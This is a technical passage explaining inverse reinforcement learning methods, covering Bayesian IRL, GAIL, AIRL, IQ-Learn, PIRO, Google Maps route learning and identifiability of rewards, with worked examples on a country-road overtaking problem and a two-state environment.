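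Their method starts with a prior, a probability for each possible reward before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded actions under a given reward, for which they use the Boltzmann-rational model. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the probability of each reward after seeing the data:

$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_i\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)}}{\sum_a e^{\alpha Q^*(s_i,a;R)}}$$

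For example, suppose overtaking on the country road costs the driver 1, 3 or 5, and the observer starts with no preference among them. The driver then overtakes on six of ten occasions. The last column shows the expected return from always overtaking on the busier road, where attempts succeed with probability 0.3:

| Cost | Prior | Chance of overtaking | Posterior | Return on the busier road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
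| 1 | 33% | 64% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 33% | 54% | 48% | −6.5 |
| 5 | 33% | 23% | 2% | −14.8 |

The recordings nearly rule out a penalty of 5 but don't show whether it is 1 or 3. On the busier road, an agent that assumed the most probable penalty, 1, would overtake, and there is almost an even chance that this would be a bad mistake. Following instead would give a return of 0 whatever the penalty.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the reward is uncertain, the policy with the best average value over the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. This holds because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. Here the mean cost is 2.05, and on the busier road overtaking is worthwhile only when the cost is below about 1.42, so the agent should follow.

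The spread can also help the observer decide what to record next. On the busier road, the chance of overtaking would be 54% with a cost of 1 and 17% with a cost of 3, so a few recordings there would distinguish the two costs much faster.

The prior lets the observer use what they already know. A Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero, suits problems where most states probably have no reward. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's linear program returns the single most probable reward under such a prior, provided the expert is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy. For adventure games, they use a prior that links the rewards of similar states, since a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure.

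With many states, there are too many possible rewards to list, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes a random walk through them. At each step, it proposes a small change to the reward. It accepts the change if the posterior rises, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old one. Over time, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The algorithm saves computation by recomputing the optimal policy only when a change in reward makes the current policy suboptimal.

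They tested it on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The experts were either Q-learning agents that had not finished learning or agents that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The posterior mean was closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's estimate and led to better policies. But the method requires a lot of computation, and in 2022 Gleave and Toyer wrote that researchers had only demonstrated it in relatively simple environments.

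### Noise as hidden preferences

Economists reached the same formula by assuming instead that people don't choose at random. Rawat and Rust write the reward for an action as $R(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a preference shock that the person knows about and the observer doesn't. On the country road, the driver might be late for work one morning or have a nervous passenger the next. The driver always takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$.

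Suppose the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with mean zero and scale σ. An observer who can't see them will then find that

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}},\qquad V(s)=\sigma\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$$

This $V$ is the driver's expected value before the shocks arrive. With σ = 1, these are the maximum causal entropy equations, and the bonus for randomness is now the average benefit of responding to the shocks. If two actions are equally good apart from the shocks, a driver who picks the better one each time gains an average of ln 2 (about 0.69), which is also the entropy of a fair coin toss.

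Rawat and Rust find the economists' reading easier to justify, because it isn't clear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. They also mention a third reading, from Matejka and McKay (2015), in which entropy represents the effort of finding out which option is best. That result covers a single choice, and extending it to sequences of choices would require a model of how people learn.

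We can't distinguish these readings by observing behaviour on one road, but they lead to different advice. Suppose a driver overtakes 42% of the time, and an automated car instead always takes the action with the higher $Q$. If the driver's choices varied because of error, the car is an improvement, but if they varied because of shocks that the car can't detect, it will sometimes follow a lorry when the driver would have had a good reason to overtake.

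Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, prove that for linear rewards the maximum causal entropy method is equivalent to an algorithm that Rust developed in the 1980s. The two methods produce the same policy and follow the same gradient. Both are slow because they solve the soft Bellman equation again after every change to the weights.

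Machine-learning researchers can use a method from economics that requires less computation. It estimates the expert's choice probabilities directly from the recordings and uses them to approximate the soft values, so it doesn't have to solve the equation each time. The weights are less accurate if the first estimate is poor. If the first estimate is close enough, repeating the procedure with updated probabilities leads to the same answer as Rust's algorithm. Sanghvi and colleagues report that this usually takes fewer than ten rounds.

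## Neural reward models and large datasets

Most methods for inferring a reward solve a complete planning problem every time they change the reward. This is easy on the country road, but the work grows quickly with the number of states. Rawat and Rust note that the number of operations in one pass of the Bellman equation is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 continuous variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. A grid with only ten values per variable would have 100 trillion states, and the algorithm would have to plan over all of them again after every change to the reward.

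Hand-picked features are a second obstacle, and they can be very specific. One reward for table tennis included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. From 2016, several groups tried to remove both obstacles by using a neural network to compute the reward from the raw state and training the policy and the reward together.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, started from the maximum entropy model. The difficult part is its normalising sum $Z$, which adds up $e^{R(\zeta)}$ over all possible paths ζ. They estimated it from $M$ sampled paths:

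$$Z\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{R(\zeta_j)}}{q(\zeta_j)}$$

Here $q$ is the probability with which the sampler picks a path. Dividing by it corrects for paths that the sampler picks too often.

For example, the driver has three routes, with zero, one and two bridges, and a weight of −0.30 per bridge. The true $Z$ is 1 + 0.74 + 0.55 = 2.29. If the sampler picks the route with no bridges 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the fraction in the formula is 1.25, 7.41 or 5.49, depending on the route. Its average approaches 2.29 over many samples, but a small batch could easily contain only trips without bridges and give 1.25. If the sampler instead used the model's own probabilities of 44%, 32% and 24%, the fraction would be 2.29 for every route, and one sample would be enough.

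The best sampler is therefore the policy that the current reward implies, but finding that policy is the planning problem the method is supposed to avoid. Finn and colleagues improved the two together:

1. Run the robot a few times with the current controller, and add these runs to the earlier samples.
2. Adjust the reward network so that the demonstrations score higher relative to the samples, weighting each sample by its fraction in the formula.
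3. Improve the controller slightly for the new reward, with a limit on how much it can change.
4. Repeat.

The controller doesn't have to be optimal at any intermediate stage, and the method doesn't need the transition probabilities, since the samples come from the robot itself. But a network with thousands of parameters can fit a few dozen demonstrations in many ways, so Finn and colleagues added penalties for rewards that change abruptly or fall during a demonstration.

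Guided cost learning was tested on a real robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations in which a person moved the robot's arm by hand. One task was to put a plate in a dish rack, and the other was to pour almonds into a cup. The table gives success rates for an earlier method that doesn't adapt its sampler, for the policy that guided cost learning trains alongside the reward, and for a new policy trained afterwards on the finished reward.

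| Task | Earlier method | Policy trained alongside | New policy on finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | 10% | 85% | 34% |
| Pouring, without a neural network | 0% | 0% | not tested |

Finn and colleagues also tried to write a cost function by hand for the plate task. The robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate during training. This was one attempt, and a heavier penalty on speed might have fixed the problem.

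The drop from 85% to 34% is a more serious problem for inverse reinforcement learning. On the pouring task, the learned reward was accurate only near the paths the robot had sampled, so it often failed to train a new policy. Finn and colleagues point out that one can keep the policy and discard the reward.

### A policy against a classifier

If the reward is going to be discarded, there may be no need to learn it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, looked for a way to skip that step. They considered how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. These discounted counts are like feature expectations with a separate feature for every state-action pair. Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a reward with maximum causal entropy and then training on it produces a policy whose counts are close to the expert's. The method's penalty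 on complicated rewards determines how closeness is measured.

Their method, GAIL, measures closeness with a classifier. The classifier receives a state and an action and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that they came from the expert and not from the learner. Training looks for

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\ln D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

where $H$ is the causal entropy and λ sets the size of its bonus. The algorithm alternates between the two players. It first updates the classifier to separate the expert's recordings from the learner's latest runs, then updates the policy using $-\ln(1-D)$ as its reward. Generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images, use the same kind of contest.

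Suppose the expert overtakes in 90 of 100 moments behind a lorry, and the learner in 50 of 100. The best possible classifier gives a probability of 90/140, or 0.64, that a moment of overtaking came from the expert, and 10/60, or 0.17, that a moment of staying behind the lorry did. The learner's rewards are 1.03 for overtaking and 0.18 for staying behind, so it learns to overtake more often.

Once the learner also overtakes 90% of the time, the classifier's best output is 0.5 for either action. Both actions then earn a reward of 0.69, so a new agent trained on this reward would not learn to prefer either one. The classifier's output was useful only for correcting the differences between one particular learner and the expert, which are gone at convergence.

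GAIL worked well as a method of imitation when Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a humanoid body, it matched the expert with every number of recordings they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer recordings than GAIL on one task, a simple reaching arm. GAIL's main drawback was that it needed about as many steps in the simulator as the expert had needed to learn the task from the true reward.

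### Getting a reward out of the classifier

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the classifier so that a reward would remain at the end. Their method, AIRL, fixes its form as

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The formula includes the policy's probability, $\pi(a\mid s)$, so the network only has to learn $f$. When the policy matches the expert, $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires $e^{f}$ to equal the expert's probability of taking the action. In the lorry example, $f$ is ln 0.9 = −0.11 for overtaking and ln 0.1 = −2.30 for following. A new agent trained on $f$ would learn to overtake.

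Unfortunately, it would also overtake on the busier road, where attempts usually fail, because $f$ still gives overtaking the higher score. This $f$ is the expert's advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the state's overall value. It mixes what the driver wants with how well overtaking worked on the old road. Fu and colleagues tried to separate the two by splitting $f$ into a reward $g$ and a shaping term:

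$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. Ideally, $h$ absorbs everything that comes from the environment, and $g$ keeps only what the expert wants. Fu and colleagues prove that if training reaches its optimum, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the expert's value function plus a constant. The proof needs three conditions:

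- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does $g$.
- Each action has a certain outcome.
- A chain of states connects any two states, and each neighbouring pair in the chain can follow directly from some common state.

A task that strictly alternates between two sets of states fails the last condition, because no state leads to both sets. The country road meets this condition, because an attempt to overtake can end in either state. But it fails the other two, because taking an action reduces the driver's reward and the action can fail.

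Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one environment and used it to train a policy in another. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and they then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The policy copied with GAIL scored −59 and did not move forward. An agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned to face forwards, crawled on its back legs and scored 130. The transfer succeeded, although an agent trained on the true reward scored 315. In a maze with a moved wall, the state-only reward was again the only learned reward that consistently led the agent to the goal.

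Restricting $g$ to the state can make imitation worse when the environment stays the same. On a simulated cheetah, the state-only version of AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version whose reward could also depend on the action.

### One function for the policy and the reward

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the contest. Under maximum causal entropy, the soft action values $Q$ already determine the policy, and they also determine the reward. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives

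$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

or $r = Q-\gamma V$ for short, where $V$ is the soft value of the next state. On the country road with an overtaking cost of 2, the soft action value of following is 4.97 and that of overtaking is 4.67. The soft values of the states are 5.52 behind a lorry and 7.88 on open road. Following leads back to the same state, so its reward is 4.97 − 0.9 × 5.52, which is 0. For overtaking, the average discounted value of the next state is 6.67, and the reward is 4.67 − 6.67 = −2.

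IQ-Learn therefore trains one function, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)]$$

The first part raises the reward along the expert's recordings, and φ limits it by penalising large rewards. The second part lowers the value of the starting states $s_0$, so that $Q$ can't rise everywhere. This objective has a single peak if $Q$ is a table. That isn't guaranteed if $Q$ is a neural network, but training still doesn't involve balancing $Q$ against a second, competing model.

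With one demonstration per task, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On a one-legged hopping robot, the rewards it learned had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. Garg and colleagues say the method adds fewer than 15 lines of code to a standard algorithm.

They also acknowledge that the recovered reward depends on the environment's dynamics, and the country road example shows how this can lead to the wrong behavior. In practice, the algorithm computes the reward from the next state that actually occurs. A successful attempt to overtake gets 4.67 − 0.9 × 7.88 = −2.42, and a failed one gets −0.30. With a success rate of 0.8, these average to the true reward of −2. On the busier road the success rate is 0.3, and the average is −0.94. Overtaking there is worthwhile if its reward is above about −1.42, so an agent trained on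 the recovered reward would overtake, although the true reward of −2 makes following better.

### Unstable training and recent remedies

Adversarial methods are hard to train because each player learns from an opponent that keeps changing. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, attribute the instability to crude approximations of the best policy and to sensitivity to the algorithm's settings. They compared their own method, PIRO, with 12 earlier ones, giving each a single demonstration on most tasks. The table shows average scores over five runs. The maximum likelihood method, an earlier one, avoids adversarial training by making the expert's actions as probable as possible.

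| Task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | IQ-Learn | Maximum likelihood | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 281 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 991 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Ant in a small maze | 35.6 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 25.7 |

IQ-Learn's humanoid score here is about a third of what Garg and colleagues reported, also with one demonstration. GAIL matched the expert on a humanoid in Ho and Ermon's tests but gets less than a tenth of the expert's score here. The simulators, recordings and settings differed, so the gaps don't prove that either set of results is wrong. But they suggest that these methods need careful tuning, and that a new method's advantage in its own paper may partly reflect who did the tuning.

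PIRO limits how far the reward can move in each update, much as trust-region methods in ordinary reinforcement learning limit changes to the policy. Let $\ell$ be the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, and let $\tilde\ell$ be an approximation that keeps the old policy fixed. If no reward changes by more than ε, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\ell(\text{new})\;\ge\;\tilde\ell(\text{new})-C\varepsilon$$

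An update that maximises the right-hand side can't lower the likelihood, provided the policy is exactly optimal for each reward. The paper calls this the first formal guarantee of stability in the field.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because $C$ is so large, about 193,000 on the country road. A change of at most ε in the rewards can raise $\tilde\ell$ by at most 20ε, since each policy's discounted visits add up to 10, while the penalty is 193,000ε. The right-hand side is therefore highest when the reward doesn't change. This holds for every problem the theorem covers, because $C$ is always larger than $2/(1-\gamma)$. Chen and colleagues say that the theoretical constant is often too large, and PIRO replaces it with a weight that rises after large updates and falls after small ones. The evidence for PIRO's stability is thus experimental. Its training curves were generally steadier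 than those of the other methods, though each round took 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 5 to 8 for AIRL.

The trust region explains only part of the high scores, because the maximum likelihood method has no such limit and still matched the expert on the humanoid. The difference between the two methods was much larger in the maze.

Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, kept the contest and added behaviour cloning, so the policy minimises a weighted sum of AIRL's loss and the error in predicting the expert's actions. Cloning quickly makes the learner's actions look like the expert's, which leaves the classifier with few bad examples. They therefore add random noise to the learner's actions before passing them to the classifier, a lot to some actions and very little to others. If the true rewards of the demonstrations are available, the method can also fit $f$ to them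 directly, but it then no longer infers the reward from behaviour alone.

The main test was two-player limit poker, in which the methods had no access to the true rewards. Silue and colleagues learned rewards from over a million recorded decisions by human players, trained agents on those rewards, and had the agents play an opponent trained only on its own winnings. The AIRL agent lost 693 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, while the Hybrid-AIRL agent won 96. Professionals consider a margin of 50 sizeable, but the opponent was a standard program from a software library, not a strong player.

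A simpler test, mountain car, shows what went wrong with AIRL. Its reward strongly favoured pushing right, so an agent trained on it never learned to rock back and forth out of the valley. Hybrid-AIRL's reward favoured different actions at different positions and speeds, and the agent reached the goal. Cloning alone also failed, because the classifier then learned no useful reward. Silue and colleagues compared their method only with AIRL, and they used the version whose reward depends on the action, so they can't guarantee that the learned rewards transfer.

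### Route planning in Google Maps

The largest real-world application that Rawat and Rust knew of as of August 2026 has a simpler environment than a robot's but far more data. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used 110 million trips to infer a reward for every road segment in a worldwide network of about 200 million states. Their largest model had 360 million parameters.

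Learning a reward has a practical advantage over learning a policy here. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a table of policies would need separate entries for every destination in the world. The reward for a road segment doesn't depend on the destination, so Google can compute it once, store it, and find routes with an ordinary fast route planner.

Training was still expensive, because the maximum entropy method has to add up the weights of all paths to each destination. Barnes and colleagues made it affordable in four ways:

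- They divided the world into regions and trained a separate model for each, in parallel.
- They merged road segments that have only one exit into the next segment, and split junctions with many exits into smaller ones. This made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on the routes.
- They started the backward pass from the reward of the best path to the destination, which a standard route planner finds cheaply. This saved 16% of the time.
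- They used the full probability model only for the first ten steps away from the recorded route, and assumed the best path after that.

With no probabilistic steps, the last method is essentially maximum margin planning. With one step it is the Boltzmann-rational model, and with infinitely many it is maximum entropy. With ten steps, it produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing all nearby options and approximating the rest of the trip.

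The limit also prevents a numerical failure. Maximum entropy includes paths that repeat a loop any number of times. If one lap of a loop has reward $r$, the laps contribute $1+e^{r}+e^{2r}+\dots$, which is finite only if $r$ is negative and becomes huge as $r$ approaches zero. Barnes and colleagues saw large jumps in the training error when rewards were close to zero. Even with all these reductions in computation, the final model took the equivalent of 1.4 years to train on a single graphics processor.

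The baseline was a hand-written cost equal to predicted travel time plus manually tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The table shows results for driving in nine metropolitan areas. "Overlap" is the share of road segments on either the predicted or the actual route that are on both.

| Reward | Exact matches | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 40.3% | 65.7% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% |
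| Learned, linear | 45.5% | 69.7% |
| Learned, neural network | 46.3% | 69.6% |
| Learned, one weight per road segment | 49.3% | 71.0% |
| Learned, network and segment weights | 50.3% | 70.9% |

The headline improvement of 16 to 24% in route quality is the relative increase in exact matches. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, an increase of about 16%, while overlap rose by only three percentage points. The 24% increase is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and it comes from the nine metropolitan areas because worldwide data weren't available.

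Hand-tuned penalties are a fairer baseline than travel time alone, which the Pittsburgh taxi study used, and the learned rewards still did better. Even the linear reward gained almost three points. But the neural network added less than one point more, and most of the remaining gain came from giving each road segment its own weight. The choice of algorithm mattered little, and with the largest model the ten-step method beat maximum entropy by 0.2 points.

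Segment weights don't necessarily measure drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the error. This reward helps predict routes, but it doesn't measure what drivers like and wouldn't help with a new road. The recordings also came from people using navigation. These people were presumably often following a suggested route, so the recordings partly reflect what Google Maps already recommended.

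### Language models

Text generation is also a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the longer text. Training a language model to predict each next token in written demonstrations is behaviour cloning. The model learns from text written by people but later has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

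An inverse approach would learn a reward from the same demonstrations and then train the model on answers it generates itself. A classifier could compare the model's answers with the human ones, as in GAIL. The transitions are known and certain, which removes one difficulty found in robotics, but generating complete answers during training takes much more computation than reading existing ones. Chen and colleagues list reward modelling for language models among the current uses of inverse reinforcement learning, but leave applying PIRO to it for future work.

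IQ-Learn's formula can be applied to an existing language model without training a separate reward network. The model already computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula, so one can treat the scores as $Q$. With γ = 1 and a value of zero at the end of the text, the rewards for a complete answer add up to

$$\sum_t\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]=\ln P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})+V(\text{prompt})$$

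because $Q-V$ in each state is the log-probability of the chosen token, and the remaining values cancel. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. If the model gives one answer a probability of 20% and another 2%, the first earns 2.3 more reward, whether or not it is correct. A reward obtained this way from a cloned model can score individual tokens, but it ranks complete answers only by how likely the model already was to write them.

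## What demonstrations cannot reveal about the reward

An inference method usually returns one reward, but many others would explain the demonstrations equally well. More data removes only part of this ambiguity. Even an observer who knew the expert's exact policy, meaning the probability of every action in every state, could not work out the reward from it. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data would narrow down the reward.

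An environment with two states, A and B, is enough to show the problem. In each state, the expert can stay or move to the other. Staying in B earns a reward of 1, every other action earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to move from A to B and stay there, which gives a discounted return of 9 from A and 10 from B.

### Changes that leave behaviour the same

If the observer assumes only that the expert's actions are optimal, a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, as Ng and Russell showed with their inequalities. The observer also cannot determine the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same.

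Potential shaping doesn't change the best policy, so an observer can't tell a reward from a shaped version of it. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. With γ = 0.9, giving every state a potential of −10 adds 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = 1 to each reward.

One more change is possible when an action has several outcomes. On the country road, an attempt to overtake costs 2 and succeeds with probability 0.8. The cost could equally be 2.5 for a success and nothing for a failure, since the average is still 2. Reward can move between the possible next states as long as the expected reward for each action stays the same. An outcome that never happens can have any reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state.

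### What each kind of expert reveals

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with an expert's policy under the three most common behavioural models, assuming the observer knows that policy, the environment and the discount factor.

| Expert | Rewards that explain the same policy | What the observer learns about this environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | All rewards with the same optimal actions | Which policies are best |
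| Boltzmann-rational | Those that differ by potential shaping and redistribution | How all policies rank |
| Maximum causal entropy | Those that differ by potential shaping and redistribution | How all policies rank |

The result for optimal experts requires the expert to take every optimal action at least sometimes. Otherwise the observer can't tell whether an action the expert never takes is bad or just as good as the ones it does take, and may not learn which policies are best. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so under this requirement it no longer fits an expert who avoids some action.

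Many other rewards still fit. To construct one, choose any value ψ(s) for each state and then pick rewards that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi(s')\big]\;\le\;\psi(s)$$

with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. In the two-state environment, suppose we keep the true values of 9 and 10. The reward for staying in A can then be anything below 0.9, and the reward for leaving B can be anything below 1.9. Staying in A might pay 0.8 or cost a million, and a perfect expert would move to B either way.

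A noisy expert reveals more because the frequency of a mistake depends on how bad it is. For a Boltzmann-rational expert with noise parameter α,

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\alpha\,\big[Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,b)\big]$$

With α = 1, the expert moves out of A 71% of the time. If staying in A had a reward of −1 instead of 0, the figure would be 87%. If all the rewards were twice as large, it would be 86%, so the observer can also determine their scale. The observer must know α to do this, because doubling every reward and halving α leaves the behaviour unchanged. This extra information comes from the assumed link between values and frequencies, so it is only as reliable as the behavioural model.

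The expert's action frequencies give the differences between action values in the same state, but not the level of those values, which is a separate unknown for each state. Potential shaping changes only these levels, so demonstrations cannot rule it out even when the expert is noisy.

### A reward for every choice of values

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, turned this into a formula for maximum causal entropy experts. Let λ be the weight on the entropy bonus. The expert's policy satisfies

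$$\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')-V(s)$$

where $Q$ and $V$ are the soft values. The observer knows the policy and the transition probabilities but not $V$. Replacing $V$ with an arbitrary function $v$ and solving for the reward gives

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Every choice of $v$ produces a reward that explains the policy. To check this, substitute the formula into the soft Bellman equation:

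$$\lambda\ln\sum_a\exp\Big(\frac{R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')}{\lambda}\Big)=\lambda\ln\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\lambda}=v(s)$$

The last step holds because the action probabilities sum to 1. So $v$ solves the equation, and since the equation has only one solution, $v$ is the value function for this reward. The corresponding policy is the one the observer saw.

For example, suppose λ = 1 and the expert moves out of A 70% of the time and stays in B 90% of the time. The table shows the rewards for two choices of $v$.

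| Choice | Reward if v is 0 in both states | Reward if v is 0 in A and 10 in B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Move from A | −0.36 | −9.36 |
| Stay in B | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| Move from B | −2.30 | 7.70 |

The first column is the logarithm of each action's probability. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly. Under this first reward, the expert likes moving out of A and staying in B for their own sake. Under the second, the expert accepts a large penalty to enter B because being there is valuable. The recordings fit both explanations equally well.

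Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one value for each state.

### When the environment changes

None of this does much harm in the environment where the observer recorded the demonstrations. Any reward that fits a noisy expert ranks all policies there the same way as the true reward, so an agent can safely train on it. But people usually infer a reward to use it in a different environment.

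Suppose the observer of the two-state environment ends up with a shaped version of the true reward, with a potential of −10 for B and 0 for A:

| Choice | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A | 0 | −9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 2 |
| Move from B | 0 | 10 |

Under the shaped reward, the best policy is still to move to B and stay there. From B, staying forever is worth 20, while leaving and coming back is worth 18.1.

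Now suppose that moving out of A succeeds only one time in ten. Under the true reward, the value of trying until it works satisfies

$$V(A)=0.9\,\big[0.1\times10+0.9\,V(A)\big]$$

which gives 4.74. Staying in A is worth 0, so the agent should try. Under the shaped reward, each attempt costs 9, and trying until it works is worth −37.9. An agent trained on this reward never tries.

The agent went wrong because the table gives a penalty of 9 for every attempt, including those that fail and leave the agent in A. Potential shaping alone didn't cause this. In the original shaping formula, the term for the next state depends on where the agent actually ends up, so only attempts that reach B would get the penalty. With these rewards, trying is worth 4.74 again. No attempt ever failed in the old environment, so the expert's behaviour there contained no information about what the penalty for failure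 should be.

Skalse and Abate give an example on a grid that wraps around at the edges. On slippery ground, an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. The first reward function gives 1 for any step that ends further right and −1 for any step that ends further left. The second gives −1 for a step straight right and 2 for a diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. Trying to go right has an average reward of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second, the same as under the first. The averages also match for every other direction, so the two rewards are indistinguishable on slippery ground. If the ground dries and every step goes straight, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

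Their general results apply to any behavioural model that redistribution or potential shaping leaves unchanged, which includes all three in the earlier table:

- If the transition probabilities change anywhere, even for one action in one state, a reward that fits the expert may have different optimal policies from the true reward in the new environment.
- The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions never affect the next state.
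- In both cases, whatever policy the observer saw, some pairs of rewards that explain it are as far apart as possible in the new setting.

Distance here ranges from 0, where two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. A small change in the environment can cause a large error, because the hidden part of the reward can be arbitrarily large. If moving out of A succeeds 99% of the time instead of always, an observer could still have assigned −2,000 to a failed attempt. Each attempt then lowers the reward by 20 on average, which is more than B is worth.

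A change in the discount factor can be just as harmful. With a potential of −200 for B, the shaped rewards are −180 for moving out of A, 21 for staying in B and 200 for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, staying in B forever is worth 210 and leaving is worth 208.1. With γ = 0.89, staying is worth 190.9, and leaving B to remain in A is worth 200. The best policy is now to leave B and stay in A, which is the reverse of the true best policy in both states.

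These are worst cases, so the theorems rule out a guarantee but don't imply that every inferred reward will fail elsewhere. An algorithm biased toward small or simple rewards is unlikely to assign −2,000 to an event that never occurs in the demonstrations. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm favors simple rewards, one can restrict the analysis to simple rewards. But the shaped reward with a penalty of 9 fails even though it isn't extreme.

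### Watching a second expert

A second expert with the same reward in a different environment can remove most of the ambiguity. Suppose the first expert can always move out of state A, but the second succeeds one time in ten. Both follow the maximum causal entropy model, and the observer knows both environments.

By Cao and colleagues' formula, two rewards that both explain the first expert differ by $w(s)-0.9\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')$ for some function $w$. If they also explain the second expert, the same difference must equal the corresponding expression with the second environment's probabilities and some other function $\tilde w$. Comparing the two expressions for each action gives:

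1. For staying in either state, $0.1\,w(s)=0.1\,\tilde w(s)$, so $w$ and $\tilde w$ are the same function.
2. For moving out of A, $-0.9\,w(B)=-0.09\,w(B)-0.81\,w(A)$, so $w(A)=w(B)$.

The two rewards therefore differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour in any environment of this kind. The shaped reward from the table is no longer possible, because it would make the second expert stay in A almost all the time, while the true reward makes that expert try more often than not.

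Cao and colleagues prove that this works whenever the two environments differ enough for the equations to leave only a constant undetermined. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, converted the condition into a test that a computer can run. Let $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ be the transition matrices for action $a$ in the two environments, and $n$ the number of states. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when

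$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

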